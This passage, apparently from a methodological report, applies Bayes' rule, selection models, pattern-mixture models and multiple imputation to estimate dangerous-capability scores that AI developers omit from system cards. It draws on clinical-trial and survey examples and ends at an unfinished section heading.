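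Grossman's merchant always wants buyers to think there are more apples in the box. An AI developer has less consistent interests. A high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator but attract a security company that wants to find flaws in its own software. Investors may also take it as a sign that the developer is ahead of its competitors. A low score may reassure the regulator but disappoint the security company and investors.

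The meaning of an unexplained omission probably depends on the subject. Skill at finding software flaws or designing proteins has an obvious market, but a model's ability to help novices with dangerous viruses is harder to advertise. An unexplained gap in cyber scores could therefore mean that the new model did worse than expected, while the same gap in biological weapons scores is more likely to mean that it did better.

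What a vague claim implies depends on its intended audience. Milgrom gives the example of a salesman who says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, which might lead a buyer to infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Anthropic used nearly the same phrase to compare its 5.1 models with Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Milgrom's reasoning suggests that the improvement was small if Anthropic mainly wanted to impress customers, but large if it mainly wanted the models to look safe.

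### Putting numbers on an omission

Analysts can treat an unexplained omission as evidence, but not proof, of what the missing score was. They can estimate how likely the developer would be to omit a high score and how likely it would be to omit a low one, then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the missing score is high.

In the constructed series, the fitted line predicts about 73 per cent for release 4. If scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, slightly more than the 0.3 assumed earlier, the chance that release 4 scored above 80 per cent is 16.6 per cent. Suppose the developer omits scores above the threshold with probability 0.9 and other scores with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 such releases, 166 would score above the threshold, and the developer would omit about 149 of those scores and about 250 of the other 834. So about 149 of the 399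 omitted scores, or 37 per cent, would be above the threshold.

The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after omission = odds before × P(omitted | above 80%) / P(omitted | 80% or below)

The odds before the omission are 0.166/0.834, or 0.199. Multiplying them by 0.9/0.3 gives odds of 0.597, which is again a probability of 37 per cent. The change in the odds depends only on the ratio of the two omission probabilities. If the developer is equally likely to omit a score on either side of the threshold, the chance stays at 17 per cent, whether it omits one score in ten or nine in ten.

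The table applies the same calculation to both missing releases, treating each separately.

| Chance of omitting a score above 80% | Chance of omitting a score of 80% or below | Release 4 is above 80% | Release 5 is above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 37% | 87% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The top row describes a developer that uses the test as advertising and tends to leave out low scores, so the missing score for release 4 makes it less likely that the release crossed the threshold. Release 4 would be more likely than not to have crossed it only if the developer were about five times as likely to omit a score above 80 per cent as a lower one. Release 5 is probably above the threshold in every row except the top one, mainly because the trend line already puts it there.

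A developer might also hide scores at both extremes. Suppose it withholds anything above 80 per cent, because that would look dangerous, and anything below release 3's score of 60, because that would look like a step backwards, but publishes everything in between. If release 4's score were missing, readers could be certain that it fell outside that range, but not whether it was high or low. There would be a 71 per cent chance that it was above 80 and a 29 per cent chance that it was below 60.

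An omitted score can raise the chance that a model is dangerous while lowering the chance that its developer is hiding something. Suppose that one developer in five hides every score above 80 per cent and publishes the rest, while the other four are disorganised and omit half their scores regardless of the result. The probability of omission is then 0.6 above the threshold and 0.4 below it, as in the third row. An omission at release 4 raises the chance of a score above 80 per cent from 17 to 23 per cent, but it lowers the chance that the developer hides high scores from 20 per cent to about 8. This is because a developer that hides high scores would omit the release 4 score only 17 per cent of the time, whereas a disorganised one would omit it half the time.

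At release 5, where a high score is more likely, the chance that the developer hides high scores rises from 20 per cent to about 26 per cent after an omission. In both cases, the analyst has to supply the probabilities of omission, because they can't be estimated from published scores and none of the documented retirements is a confirmed case of concealment.

### What clinical research could measure

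Medical researchers have been able to study omissions more directly because, before a trial begins, investigators often record the outcomes they plan to measure, and companies seeking approval for a drug submit trial results to a regulator. Researchers who compared these records with journal articles found that favourable results are more likely to be published, and that articles sometimes leave out planned outcomes or present a different main outcome from the one planned.

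Researchers can use a register of planned trials and the regulator's copy of the results to calculate how likely favourable and unfavourable results are to go missing, which readers of system cards have to guess. Suppose 100 trials are registered and half have favourable results. Journals publish 45 of the 50 favourable trials and 15 of the other 50. Someone who reads only the journals sees 45 successes in 60 trials, a success rate of 75 per cent instead of the true 50. Researchers with all the records can calculate that 10 per cent of favourable results and 70 per cent of unfavourable ones went unpublished, so an unfavourable result was seven times as likely to be missing.

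This approach is hard to apply to AI mainly because developers have no comparable public register of the tests they plan to run. Readers notice a dropped test only if an earlier card included it. If a developer tries a new test on release 4, dislikes the result and never mentions it, the published record contains no gap to explain. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which creates gaps that are "extremely difficult to define". Its reporting system lets developers mark a benchmark as deprecated or superseded, but this is voluntary. The system leaves commitments made before testing to separate preregistration systems.

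Independent results are also rare. In the data behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time. An outside score can therefore help fill a gap, but it won't necessarily match the one the developer left out.

The direction of bias is also clearer in drug trials, because a company testing its own drug nearly always wants it to work. A clinical outcome such as survival remains useful as drugs improve, whereas an AI evaluation can become uninformative within a year. Many omissions from system cards therefore have an innocent explanation that would make little sense for a drug trial.

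Even with a complete register, researchers would have far fewer cases to learn from than in medicine, which has thousands of trials by many sponsors. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and each can change its reporting policy between releases, so an omission rate calculated from a company's past cards might not apply to its next one.

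## Selection models

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed the trend line was correct and treated each missing release separately. But if a developer tends to omit high scores, the line through the published scores is probably too flat. With a selection model, an analyst estimates the trend and the developer's reporting habits together.

### One equation for scores and one for reporting

A selection model splits the joint probability of the scores and the reporting pattern into two factors:

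f(y, r | θ, φ) = f(y | θ) × P(r | y, φ)

Here y is all six scores in the constructed series, published or not, and r is the reporting pattern. The first factor describes how the models score, and the second is the probability of the reporting pattern given those scores. An analyst who believes the scores are missing at random (MAR) can usually ignore the second factor, so selection models are mainly for cases where ignoring it would be a mistake.

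For a capability trend, the first factor can be the same line as in the Tobit model:

zₜ = a + b t + eₜ

zₜ is the logit of release t's score, and the error eₜ follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the second factor, Diggle and Kenward (1994), in *Informative Drop‐Out in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, used a logistic regression. They had in mind patients or animals that researchers measure repeatedly until some drop out. In the constructed series, their equation gives the chance that the developer drops the test at release t after publishing every earlier score:

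logit P(dropped at release t) = φ₀ + φ₁ zₜ + φ₂ zₜ₋₁

The coefficient φ₁ multiplies the current score, which readers never see if the developer drops the test. If φ₁ is positive, the developer is more likely to drop the test when the new model scores higher. If φ₁ is zero, the decision depends only on the previous published score, as under the 60 per cent rule, and the missing scores are MAR. If φ₂ is also zero, they are missing completely at random (MCAR). The selection model assumes that a dropped test never returns, so the decision at release 4 also determines that release 5's score is missing.

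Economists had already built a similar model. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, published in a journal in 1979), Heckman studied women's wages. A woman's wage appears in the data only if she works, and she works only if she is more productive in the market than at home. Heckman therefore used one equation for wages and another for an unobserved quantity that must be above zero for the wage to appear. The errors in the two equations can be correlated, in which case the women with recorded wages are not typical of all women.

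The Tobit model is the special case in which the two equations are the same, so the score alone determines whether it appears. *The nature of sensitivity in monotone missing not at random models* (Jansen, Hens and colleagues, 2006) describes the Diggle–Kenward model as a variation on Heckman's with a logistic equation for dropout. Crouchley and Ganjali (2002) generalised the Heckman model to include the Diggle–Kenward form of dropout as a special case.

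### What each release adds to the likelihood

Let g(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) be the chance that the developer drops the test at release t. A release with a published score contributes

f(zₜ) × [1 − g(zₜ₋₁, zₜ)]

to the likelihood, which is the density of its score around the line multiplied by the chance that the developer kept the test. For the first release with no score, the analyst doesn't know zₜ and has to average over every value it might have had:

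∫ f(zₜ) × g(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) dzₜ

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces the logistic curve with the step from the Bayes' rule example. The developer drops the test with probability 0.9 if the new score is above 80 per cent and 0.3 otherwise, and σ is 0.4 logits. Release 3 scored 60 per cent, almost exactly on the line, where the density is 0.997. The developer keeps the test at that score with probability 0.7, so Release 3 contributes 0.997 × 0.7, or 0.70. Release 4 again has a 16.6 per cent chance of exceeding 80 per cent, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.166 + 0.3 × 0.834, or 0.40.

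A steeper line that forecast exactly 80 per cent for release 4 would raise that release's contribution to 0.60, because the omission would be more likely. The missing score therefore raises the estimated slope. The effect is fairly weak, since a steeper line fits the four published scores less well. If the developer were equally likely to drop the test on either side of the threshold, release 4 would contribute the same amount whatever the slope, and the missing score would not affect the estimate.

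With a logistic curve, the integral has no simple formula, so a computer has to approximate it. Molenberghs and Verbeke add in *The Diggle-Kenward model for dropout* (2006) that the likelihood tends to be rather flat, so very different values of φ₁ can fit the data about equally well.

### A forecast that allows for concealment

Now suppose the developer omits release 4's score exactly when it exceeds 80 per cent. The fitted line forecasts 0.998 logits, or 73 per cent, and σ is still 0.4. Since the score is missing, it must lie in the part of the bell curve above 1.386 logits. The average of that part is

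expected missing score = forecast + σ × n(k) / [1 − Φ(k)]

where k is the distance from the forecast to the threshold in standard deviations, n(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and 1 − Φ(k) is the area beyond it. Here k is (1.386 − 0.998)/0.4, or 0.971. The height is 0.249 and the area is 0.166, so their ratio is 1.50. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a correction of 0.60 logits, which raises the forecast from 0.998 to about 1.60. That converts to 83 per cent.

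The ratio n(k)/[1 − Φ(k)], known as the inverse Mills ratio, grows as the omission becomes more surprising. At release 5, where the line already forecasts 83 per cent, about 70 per cent of possible scores are above the threshold. If release 5 were the first omission, the correction would be only 0.20 logits and the expected missing score would be 86 per cent.

A published score needs a correction in the other direction. Under this rule, the developer would include release 4's score in the system card only if it was 80 per cent or less, and such scores average 0.879 logits, or 71 per cent. A reader who saw many published scores from developers like this one would think models were slightly weaker than they are.

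The calculation so far holds the line fixed. Refitting the line to include the omission at release 4 is the same as the earlier Tobit fit with a lower bound of 80 per cent, because under such a strict rule a score is missing only if it is above 80. With σ at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the slope is about 0.74 and the line reaches the threshold at release 3.9.

Heckman's method corrects for selection bias when the analyst doesn't know the rule that determines which observations appear in the data. The analyst first estimates each observation's chance of appearing, calculates the inverse Mills ratio from it, and adds the ratio to the regression as an extra variable. The size of the ratio's coefficient shows how strongly the errors in the selection equation and the regression are related. In data on married women, Heckman found important selection bias in estimates of how much they worked but little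 in estimates of their hourly wages.

The first step fails for the constructed series. The developer published every score up to release 3 and none afterwards, so the release number predicts perfectly which scores are missing. No finite coefficient on release number fits best, because one of larger magnitude always fits slightly better.

### Where the information comes from

Without data on the missing scores, an analyst can estimate how reporting depends on them in two ways. The first is to assume the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, and check which part of it is missing from the published scores.

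In this example, 100 releases from different developers all have the same forecast as release 4. The developers publish 83 scores of 80 per cent or less and ten scores above 80, and omit the other seven. The table compares a normal distribution and a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits.

| | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed t |
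|---|---|---|
| Expected at 80% or below | 83 | 90 |
| Expected above 80% | 17 | 10 |
| Published at 80% or below | 83 | 83 |
| Published above 80% | 10 | 10 |
| Implied missing at 80% or below | 0 | 7 |
| Implied missing above 80% | 7 | 0 |

An analyst who assumes the bell curve would conclude that developers hid seven alarming scores. With the t distribution, which puts more scores close to the forecast and more at the extremes but fewer in between, the analyst would conclude from the same data that all seven missing scores were below the threshold. The exact shape of the 93 published scores might favour one curve over the other, but four published scores would be too few to do so.

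The other source of information is a variable that affects whether a score appears but not the score itself. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. Suppose half of 200 comparable releases use a long report format that requires every score, and half use a short format that lets the developer choose which scores to include.

| | Long format | Short format |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 80% or below | 83 | 58 |
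| Published, above 80% | 17 | 2 |
| Missing | 0 | 40 |

If the format has no effect on scores, about 83 of the models with short reports should also score at or below the threshold and 17 above it. The 40 missing scores must then include 25 from the lower group and 15 from the upper one. Developers using the short format therefore omitted 30 per cent of low scores and 88 per cent of high ones. This calculation doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve.

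The published scores would also show signs of selection. Only 3 per cent of published scores are above 80 with the short format, compared with 17 per cent with the long one, although a report's format can't make a model less capable. Heckman described the same problem in wage data, where having children can appear to affect women's wages when it only affects which women work.

### Would a change in report format work?

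A company-wide change in report format could serve as such a variable, but only if it is unrelated to how capable the next model is. A developer that shortens all its system cards may drop a virology test for reasons unrelated to virology, which makes the change a plausible candidate, but real changes often fail the capability condition. Anthropic rewrote its risk policy in the same month that it opened Claude Mythos Preview for internal use, and it later reported that its capability index had begun to rise faster. An analyst who treated the new policy as unrelated to scores would compare weaker models under the old policy with a much stronger model under the new one.

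A permanent, one-time change in report format gives little information, even if its timing is unrelated to the scores. A break in the scores at that point could come from either the format or the models. To separate the two, an analyst would need to compare the developer with others that kept the old format and whose models were improving at the same pace. If a developer drops the test from every short report, those reports give no evidence of which scores the developer prefers to hide.

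Temporary practical problems are a better candidate. A computing failure or an outside tester's holiday might prevent one test from running on one release without affecting what the model would have scored. But capable models can take longer to test, so a shortage of time isn't always independent of the score. Outsiders also rarely learn about failures in enough detail to use them. Economists often struggle to find variables that affect selection and can credibly be left out of the main equation, so Honoré and Hu (2020) studied how much analysts can learn without an exclusion restriction.

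### Two unusual cows

Diggle and Kenward tried their model on two dairy cow datasets and one from a depression trial. They found evidence in all three that dropout depended on unseen values, and in two the evidence had "some strength". One of the dairy datasets became a standard cautionary example for the method.

A study of dairy cows recorded the milk yields of 107 animals over two years. In the second year, 27 of them developed mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, and their yields were no longer usable. Molenberghs and Verbeke recount that Diggle and Kenward's analysis gave strong evidence that, without the disease, these cows would have given unusual amounts of milk that year compared with what their first-year yields predicted.

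Kenward (1998), in *Selection models for repeated measurements with non-random dropout*, reanalyzed the data and found two cows that stood out in a simple plot. When he removed them, the evidence that dropout depended on unseen yields disappeared. It also disappeared when he kept all 107 cows but modeled second-year yields with a heavy-tailed t distribution instead of a normal distribution. He concluded that he could model the data plausibly without assuming that dropout depended on unseen yields.

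The two cows had complete records, and their yields rose by an extreme amount between the two years. Because a bell curve is symmetric, a few very large rises without equally large falls can make it look as if the falls are missing from the data. That is probably why the original analysis suggested selective dropout. A heavy-tailed curve allows for occasional extreme values, so under it the large rises are not evidence of missing falls.

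Jansen and colleagues produced a similar effect deliberately. In a dataset of skull heights from 50 rats, they added 20 units to every measurement for four rats, without changing which values were missing. This change alone raised the test statistic for dependence on unseen values from 0.1 to 2.9, still below the usual cut-off of 3.84.

They also found that the test's usual cut-off of 3.84 was too low. They simulated 800 datasets in which dropout depended only on observed values, each with 200 subjects and up to three measurements per subject. The test should have given a false alarm in 5 per cent of these datasets, but with the usual cut-off it did so in more than 10 per cent. A 5 per cent rate would have required a cut-off of 9.17. Larger samples did not help much, and neither did bootstrap methods, which estimate the cut-off by simulating new datasets from a fitted model.

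Later methods are somewhat less fragile. *Robust estimation of dropout models using hierarchical likelihood* presents one, applies it to the mastitis data, and states that it "reduces (but never removes)" the effect of wrong assumptions.

### Series of four to eight releases

An AI developer's series is much shorter than any of these datasets. The model for the constructed series has six unknowns: the line's intercept and slope, the scatter σ, and the three coefficients in the reporting equation. The analyst must estimate them from four scores and one decision to drop the test.

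That decision is equally consistent with the 60 per cent rule and with a rule based on the unseen score. Eight releases would give a better estimate of the line, but if the series stops for good, it still contains only one decision to stop.

An analyst who pools many evaluations must assume that developers treat them all alike. But the earlier table lists only 12 main retirements, fewer than half the number of missing rows, and their reasons differ so much that one set of coefficients is unlikely to describe them all.

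A sudden jump in capability could have the same effect as the two unusual cows. If one new model scores far above its developer's earlier trend, a selection model that assumes bell-shaped errors may fit best when it treats scores elsewhere as selectively missing. But the jump might come from a new training method and have nothing to do with reporting.

With so little data, an analyst should use a selection model to work out what would follow if a developer had hidden a score, not to find out whether it did. The analyst chooses a value for φ₁, fits the line, and repeats this with other values to see whether the conclusion changes. Molenberghs and Verbeke similarly suggest fitting several plausible models to see how stable the results are. They think it equally wrong to ignore MNAR models and to rely on a single one. The correction of 0.60 logits at release 4 is an example of an offset δ, the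 assumed difference between an unreported score and the trend's prediction. An analyst can also set δ directly.

### When capability drives both

In the Diggle–Kenward model, the missing score itself affects whether the developer drops the test. In a shared-parameter model, an unobserved quantity u, here the model's underlying capability, affects both the score and the decision to report:

f(y, r) = ∫ f(y | u) × P(r | u) × f(u) du

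*Bayesian Joint Modeling for Longitudinal Magnitude Data with Informative Dropout* (2024) applies such a model to critical care data and assumes that outcomes influence dropout only through the shared quantities.

The difference matters for release 4. Suppose the scatter of 0.4 logits has two independent sources: uncertainty about the model's capability, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and chance variation on the particular test, with a standard deviation of 0.24. (Independent variances add, and 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.4².) If the developer drops the test whenever capability, measured on the same scale, is above the 80 per cent threshold, the expected missing score is 1.54 logits, or 82 per cent, close to the 83 per cent from the rule based on the score. But the chance that the missing score is above the threshold falls from 100 per cent under the score rule to 71 per cent, because a model whose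 capability is above the threshold can still score below it by chance.

In the standard versions of these models, each patient has a single value of u that stays the same throughout the study. *A discrete time event-history approach to informative drop-out* (2013) identifies this as a limitation. The limitation is serious for AI because each release is supposed to be more capable than the last. One solution is to let dropout depend on the current level of the unobserved quantity, which is an option in *Joint models for the longitudinal analysis of measurement scales* (2021).

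Using a single shared quantity can also overstate how closely scores and reporting are related, because two developers with equally capable models may differ in how willing they are to publish. *A bi-dimensional finite mixture model for longitudinal data subject to dropout* (2017) gives each subject separate quantities for outcomes and dropout, which can be imperfectly correlated. For system cards, these could be a developer's technical level and its reluctance to publish. An analyst would need series from many developers to estimate how the two are related.

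Shared-parameter models are useful for system cards because, if release 4's card still reports other tests, the analyst can use them to estimate u and then the missing score. This works well when a developer reports less because a model has passed a general capability threshold. Like item response theory, it fails when the developer drops one test because of a surprising result on that test alone.

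## Pattern-mixture models

An analyst using a pattern-mixture model has to assume how far the unreported scores differ from what the reported ones suggest. This is simpler than describing how a developer's decision to drop a test depends on the score, which a selection model requires.

### Scores within each pattern

Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, reversed the factorisation used in selection models:

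f(y, r) = f(y | r) × P(r)

P(r) is the frequency of each reporting pattern, and f(y | r) is the distribution of scores among series with that pattern. If a dropped test never returns, the last release with a published score identifies the pattern, so the constructed series has pattern 3. A complete series, with scores for all six releases, has pattern 5. To get the overall distribution of scores, the analyst averages f(y | r) over the patterns, weighting each by its frequency.

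Splitting the scores into reported and unreported ones gives the same three parts as in the proof by Molenberghs and colleagues:

f(y, r) = f(y_mis | y_obs, r) × f(y_obs | r) × P(r)

Published scores can supply only the last two. *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data* notes that, in practice, fitting the model therefore means specifying f(y_mis | y_obs, r), the distribution of the unreported scores.

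The earlier example of 100 developers shows how little is left to assume. Sixty of them published a score for their next model, and a fifth of those scores were above 80 per cent. If q is the share of the 40 unpublished scores that were above 80, then

share of all models above 80% = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × q

The data supply every number except q. If scores are missing at random (MAR), q is 0.2 and the result is the earlier figure of 20 per cent. Across all possible values of q, the result ranges from 12 to 52 per cent.

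*Strategies to fit pattern-mixture models* (Thijs, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2002) describes these models as "under-identified" by construction and presents this as an asset, because it forces analysts to think about their assumptions.

### Borrowing from other evaluations

One way to fill the gap is to borrow from evaluations that the developer reported for longer. Thijs and colleagues call such rules identifying restrictions. For release 4 of a series that stops at release 3, they take the form

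f₃(y₄ | y₀, …, y₃) = ω f₄(y₄ | y₀, …, y₃) + (1 − ω) f₅(y₄ | y₀, …, y₃)

Here f₃, f₄ and f₅ are the distributions in series that end at releases 3, 4 and 5, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. If ω is 0, the analyst borrows only from complete series, and if it is 1, only from the nearest pattern, the series that lasted one release longer. The analyst can also borrow from every series with a score for release 4, weighting each pattern by how common it is among series with the same history. For tests that never return, this last choice is equivalent to assuming MAR.

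Suppose the developer has 12 other evaluations with the same scores up to release 3. Four of them rose by an average of 0.9 logits at release 4, and the developer then dropped them. It still reports the other eight, whose scores rose by 0.3 logits at release 4 and another 0.3 at release 5. The table converts the average gains to percentages. All three choices use the complete series for release 5, because only those have a score for it.

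| Borrowed from | ω | Release 4 | Release 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete series | 0 | 67% | 73% |
| All available series | 1/3 | 71% | 77% |
| Nearest pattern | 1 | 79% | 83% |

Complete series are a poor guide to missing scores if developers retire the tests on which models improve fastest. The tests that remain have room for higher scores, often because progress on them has been slow. For example, scores on OpenAI's DNA design test were nearly flat across five models. An analyst who used them to fill in GPT-6 Astra's score on Capture the Flag would assume almost no progress, although Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer cyber benchmarks.

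The nearest pattern looks safer, since the developer may have had similar reasons for dropping tests one release apart. *Nonparametric Pattern-Mixture Models for Inference with Missing Data* (2019) translates such restrictions into conditions on dropout. The nearest pattern requires that, among tests that ended at release 3 or release 4, the relative chance of ending at each does not depend on the release 4 score once the earlier scores are known. If the developer dropped some tests before publishing their release 4 scores because those scores were close to the ceiling, the condition fails and the nearest pattern still gives too low a prediction.

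Borrowing from all available series avoids an arbitrary choice of donor but assumes MAR, which is often in doubt. It also gives the most weight to the most common pattern, which in the example is that of the eight slow tests.

Thijs and colleagues compared the three restrictions on data from a trial of two drugs, vorozole and megestrol acetate, in 452 women with advanced breast cancer. The women answered questionnaires about their quality of life until they left the study, mainly because of relapse or death. In an analysis of patients with no more than three follow-up measurements, quality of life appeared to rise after dropout when the missing data were borrowed from complete cases. Thijs and colleagues found this unlikely, because the women who stayed had the best prognosis, and preferred borrowing from the nearest pattern. Evaluations may have the opposite bias, since the tests that stay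 in system cards may be those on which models have improved least.

With nearly all the follow-up data, the drugs appeared to differ only under the restriction that assumes MAR, which uses all available cases. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the drugs were equally good, was 0.049 under that restriction, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. It was 0.76 for complete cases and 0.94 for the nearest pattern.

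These methods need many series, with several in each pattern. Thijs and colleagues removed three patients because each was the only one with her pattern. Real developers have far fewer than 12 spare evaluations with matching histories, so an analyst of system cards usually has to extend the line through the series itself. Thijs and colleagues tried extending a separate fitted curve for each pattern and advised against it, because the extrapolations could be implausible. With a single series of four scores, the best an analyst can do is vary the extrapolation and see what changes.

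### An offset from the trend

The analyst takes the value the trend predicts for an unreported score, in logits, and adds a single offset, δ. A positive δ means the model did better than the trend predicts. If δ is zero, the unreported scores follow the same trend as the reported ones.

The tutorial *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* also describes multiplying the predicted values by a constant instead of adding an offset. This works badly for percentages because it can take a score past 100, which an offset in logits cannot do. For example, raising release 5's predicted 83 per cent by a quarter would give 104 per cent.

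To see how δ changes the trend, suppose that both missing scores have the same offset and refit the line to all six scores. The release numbers 0 to 5 have an average of 2.5, so the least-squares slope is

slope = Σ (t − 2.5) zₜ / Σ (t − 2.5)²

where zₜ is the logit of release t's score. The denominator is 6.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 6.25, or 17.5. If δ is zero, both new points lie exactly on the old line, and adding them leaves its slope at 0.597. Raising both by δ adds 1.5δ + 2.5δ, or 4δ, to the numerator. Since 4/17.5 is 0.229,

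refitted slope = 0.597 + 0.229δ

| δ | Release 4 | Release 5 | Refitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 64% | 0.369 |
| 0 | 73% | 83% | 0.597 |
| 1 | 88% | 93% | 0.826 |

The two releases can have different offsets, δ₄ and δ₅. The slope is then 0.597 + 0.086δ₄ + 0.143δ₅, so an error in δ₅ changes the slope more than an equal error in δ₄.

A common offset describes a single jump after release 3, followed by progress at the old pace. The refitted line is a compromise between the scores before and after the jump. With δ at 1, it puts release 3 at 70 per cent, although the developer reported 60. If the analyst thinks progress sped up permanently, the offset should grow with each release. An offset of δ at release 4 and 2δ at release 5 gives a slope of 0.597 + 0.371δ, so "an offset of 1" is incomplete unless the analyst states how it applies to later releases.

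### Multiple imputation with an offset

Filling in the missing scores creates a new problem. Software that receives six scores will treat all six as measurements and report too much certainty about the slope. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling the gaps many times with different plausible values. Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter (2026), in *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, summarise the method as impute, analyse and pool. For the constructed series with δ at 0.5, it works as follows:

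1. Fit the line to the four reported scores.
2. Draw a plausible line at random, allowing for the uncertainty in the fitted one. Suppose this line has a slope of 0.70 and passes through the average of the reported scores. It predicts 1.25 logits for release 4 and 1.95 for release 5.
3. Add δ to each prediction, which gives 1.75 and 2.45.
4. Add random scatter, because real scores don't fall exactly on a line. If the draws are −0.2 and 0.1, the completed scores are 1.55 and 2.55 logits, or 83 and 93 per cent.
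5. Fit a new line to the six scores and record its slope, here 0.78, and the squared standard error.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 K times and pool the results.

The pooled slope is the average over the K repetitions. Rubin's rules give its variance:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/K) B

W is the average squared standard error within the completed series, and B is the variance of the slopes across them. An analyst who fills the gaps only once cannot calculate B.

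The table shows the resulting 95 per cent intervals for large K, with the scatter σ again set at 0.3 logits. The analyst has to set σ by hand because the four reported scores lie so close to the line that an estimate from them would be about 0.007, which would make every interval far too narrow.

| Treatment of the missing scores | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.597 | 0.33 to 0.86 |
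| Filled in once with the line's predictions | 0.597 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| Multiple imputation, δ = 0 | 0.597 | 0.33 to 0.86 |
| Multiple imputation, δ = 0.5 | 0.712 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Multiple imputation, δ uncertain (average 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.597 | 0.08 to 1.12 |

Filling in the missing scores once nearly halves the width of the interval without adding any information. Multiple imputation with δ set to zero gives exactly the original interval, as it should, because the imputed scores came from the four real ones.

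A fixed offset of 0.5 moves the interval but doesn't widen it, because the calculation includes no uncertainty about δ. An analyst who is unsure of δ should draw a new value in each repetition. If those draws have a standard deviation of 1, the interval almost doubles in width and barely excludes a flat trend.

For a single straight line, the slope formula gives the same central estimates as imputation with much less work. Imputation is more useful when the analyst has several incomplete evaluations with different offsets, or wants other results from the completed scores, such as the chance that release 5 crossed the threshold.

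### Different offsets for different reasons

*Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used separate offsets in a health survey of more than 34,000 adults in Zambia. About 32 per cent had no HIV test result, often because they had refused the test. The survey had also asked about earlier tests, and the answers gave four groups: people who said they were positive, said they were negative, refused to disclose their last result, or said they had never been tested.

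Leacy and colleagues added δ to the log-odds that a person with no test result was HIV-positive. They kept δ at zero for people who said they were positive, since 97 per cent of the people in this group who took the test were positive. They allowed large positive values of δ for people who refused to disclose a result and for people who reported a negative one, because some in the second group might know or suspect that they were positive.

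The estimated share of adults with HIV was 18.1 per cent under the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption. Multiplying the odds of HIV by five for everyone without a result raised it to 24.9 per cent. Leacy and colleagues then used what they knew about why results were missing to apply the factor of five only to the two groups they most distrusted, which gave an estimate of 21.3 per cent and removed about half of the increase.

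An analyst of system cards can do the same with the developer's stated reason for dropping a test. If the test is missing because outside testers were on holiday, an adjustment of zero is the obvious choice, but other reasons are harder to translate into a number.

When a developer drops a test because of saturation, the offset should be zero if the developer relied on an older model's published score, and positive if it ran the test and dropped it after seeing a score near the ceiling.

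However, a negative offset is right if the ceiling is lower than the trend assumes. If only 70 per cent of the questions on the constructed test were answerable, release 5 could not score the predicted 83 per cent, and its offset could be no higher than −0.75. The logit scale also exaggerates small differences near the top. An offset of 1 raises a score of 60 per cent to 80, but it raises Sol's 96.7 per cent on Capture the Flag only to 98.8. The test could hardly distinguish 96.7 from 98.8, yet the offset changes the slope as much there as it does at 60 per cent. Slopes fitted to saturated tests therefore depend heavily on a quantity that those tests can no longer measure.

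If a test was faulty and the developer doesn't say whether the fault raised or lowered scores, as with Anthropic's computational biology tasks, a wide range of offsets centred on zero reflects that uncertainty.

If the developer explains what was wrong with the test, the analyst should move the centre of the assumed offsets accordingly. For example, some problems in OPQA were unsolvable, so models would score higher on a repaired test. But if the fault was there from the start, it affected the earlier scores too. An analyst predicting the score on the old test may then need no offset, while one estimating the underlying capability should also correct the earlier scores.

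Even a range of offsets centred on zero can slightly lower the average predicted score, although it leaves the average slope unchanged. For example, offsets of −1 and 1 turn release 4's predicted 73 per cent into 50 and 88 per cent, which average 69.

Extending the series may also make no sense. Thijs and colleagues faced this problem with patients who had died and so had no later quality of life to measure. They point out that a pattern-mixture model lets the analyst stop at the last measurement, whereas a selection model always extrapolates, at least implicitly. An analyst who thinks a test was never valid can likewise decline to predict later scores.

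**Suspected concealment.** If a developer is suspected of omitting scores to make its model look safe, the offset should be positive, and it should be larger when the suspicion is stronger. In the earlier example, where the developer hid every score above 80 per cent, the correction at release 4 was 0.60 logits. Suppose the developer instead omitted such scores three times as often as lower ones. About 37 per cent of the omitted scores would then be above the threshold, averaging 0.60 above the trend, and the other 63 per cent would average 0.12 below it. The expected offset would be 0.37 × 0.60 − 0.63 × 0.12, or about 0.15 logits.

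The offset should be smaller at release 5, as the earlier correction was, and negative for a developer that uses the test to advertise its models. The greatest risk is circular reasoning, in which an analyst picks a large positive δ because the developer seems untrustworthy, then cites the steeper trend as evidence that the developer hid something.

When the developer gives no reason, scores may be missing for a mixture of reasons. Leacy and colleagues faced this problem with people who had never had an HIV test. Some lacked access, some thought they were at low risk and some feared the result. Leacy and colleagues first allowed the odds to differ by a factor of 0.75 to 1.33 but later suggested that 0.5 to 2 might be more reasonable. OpenAI did not explain why it omitted its cyber range, so the offsets for that evaluation should similarly span more values than those for a documented retirement.

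### Compared with selection models

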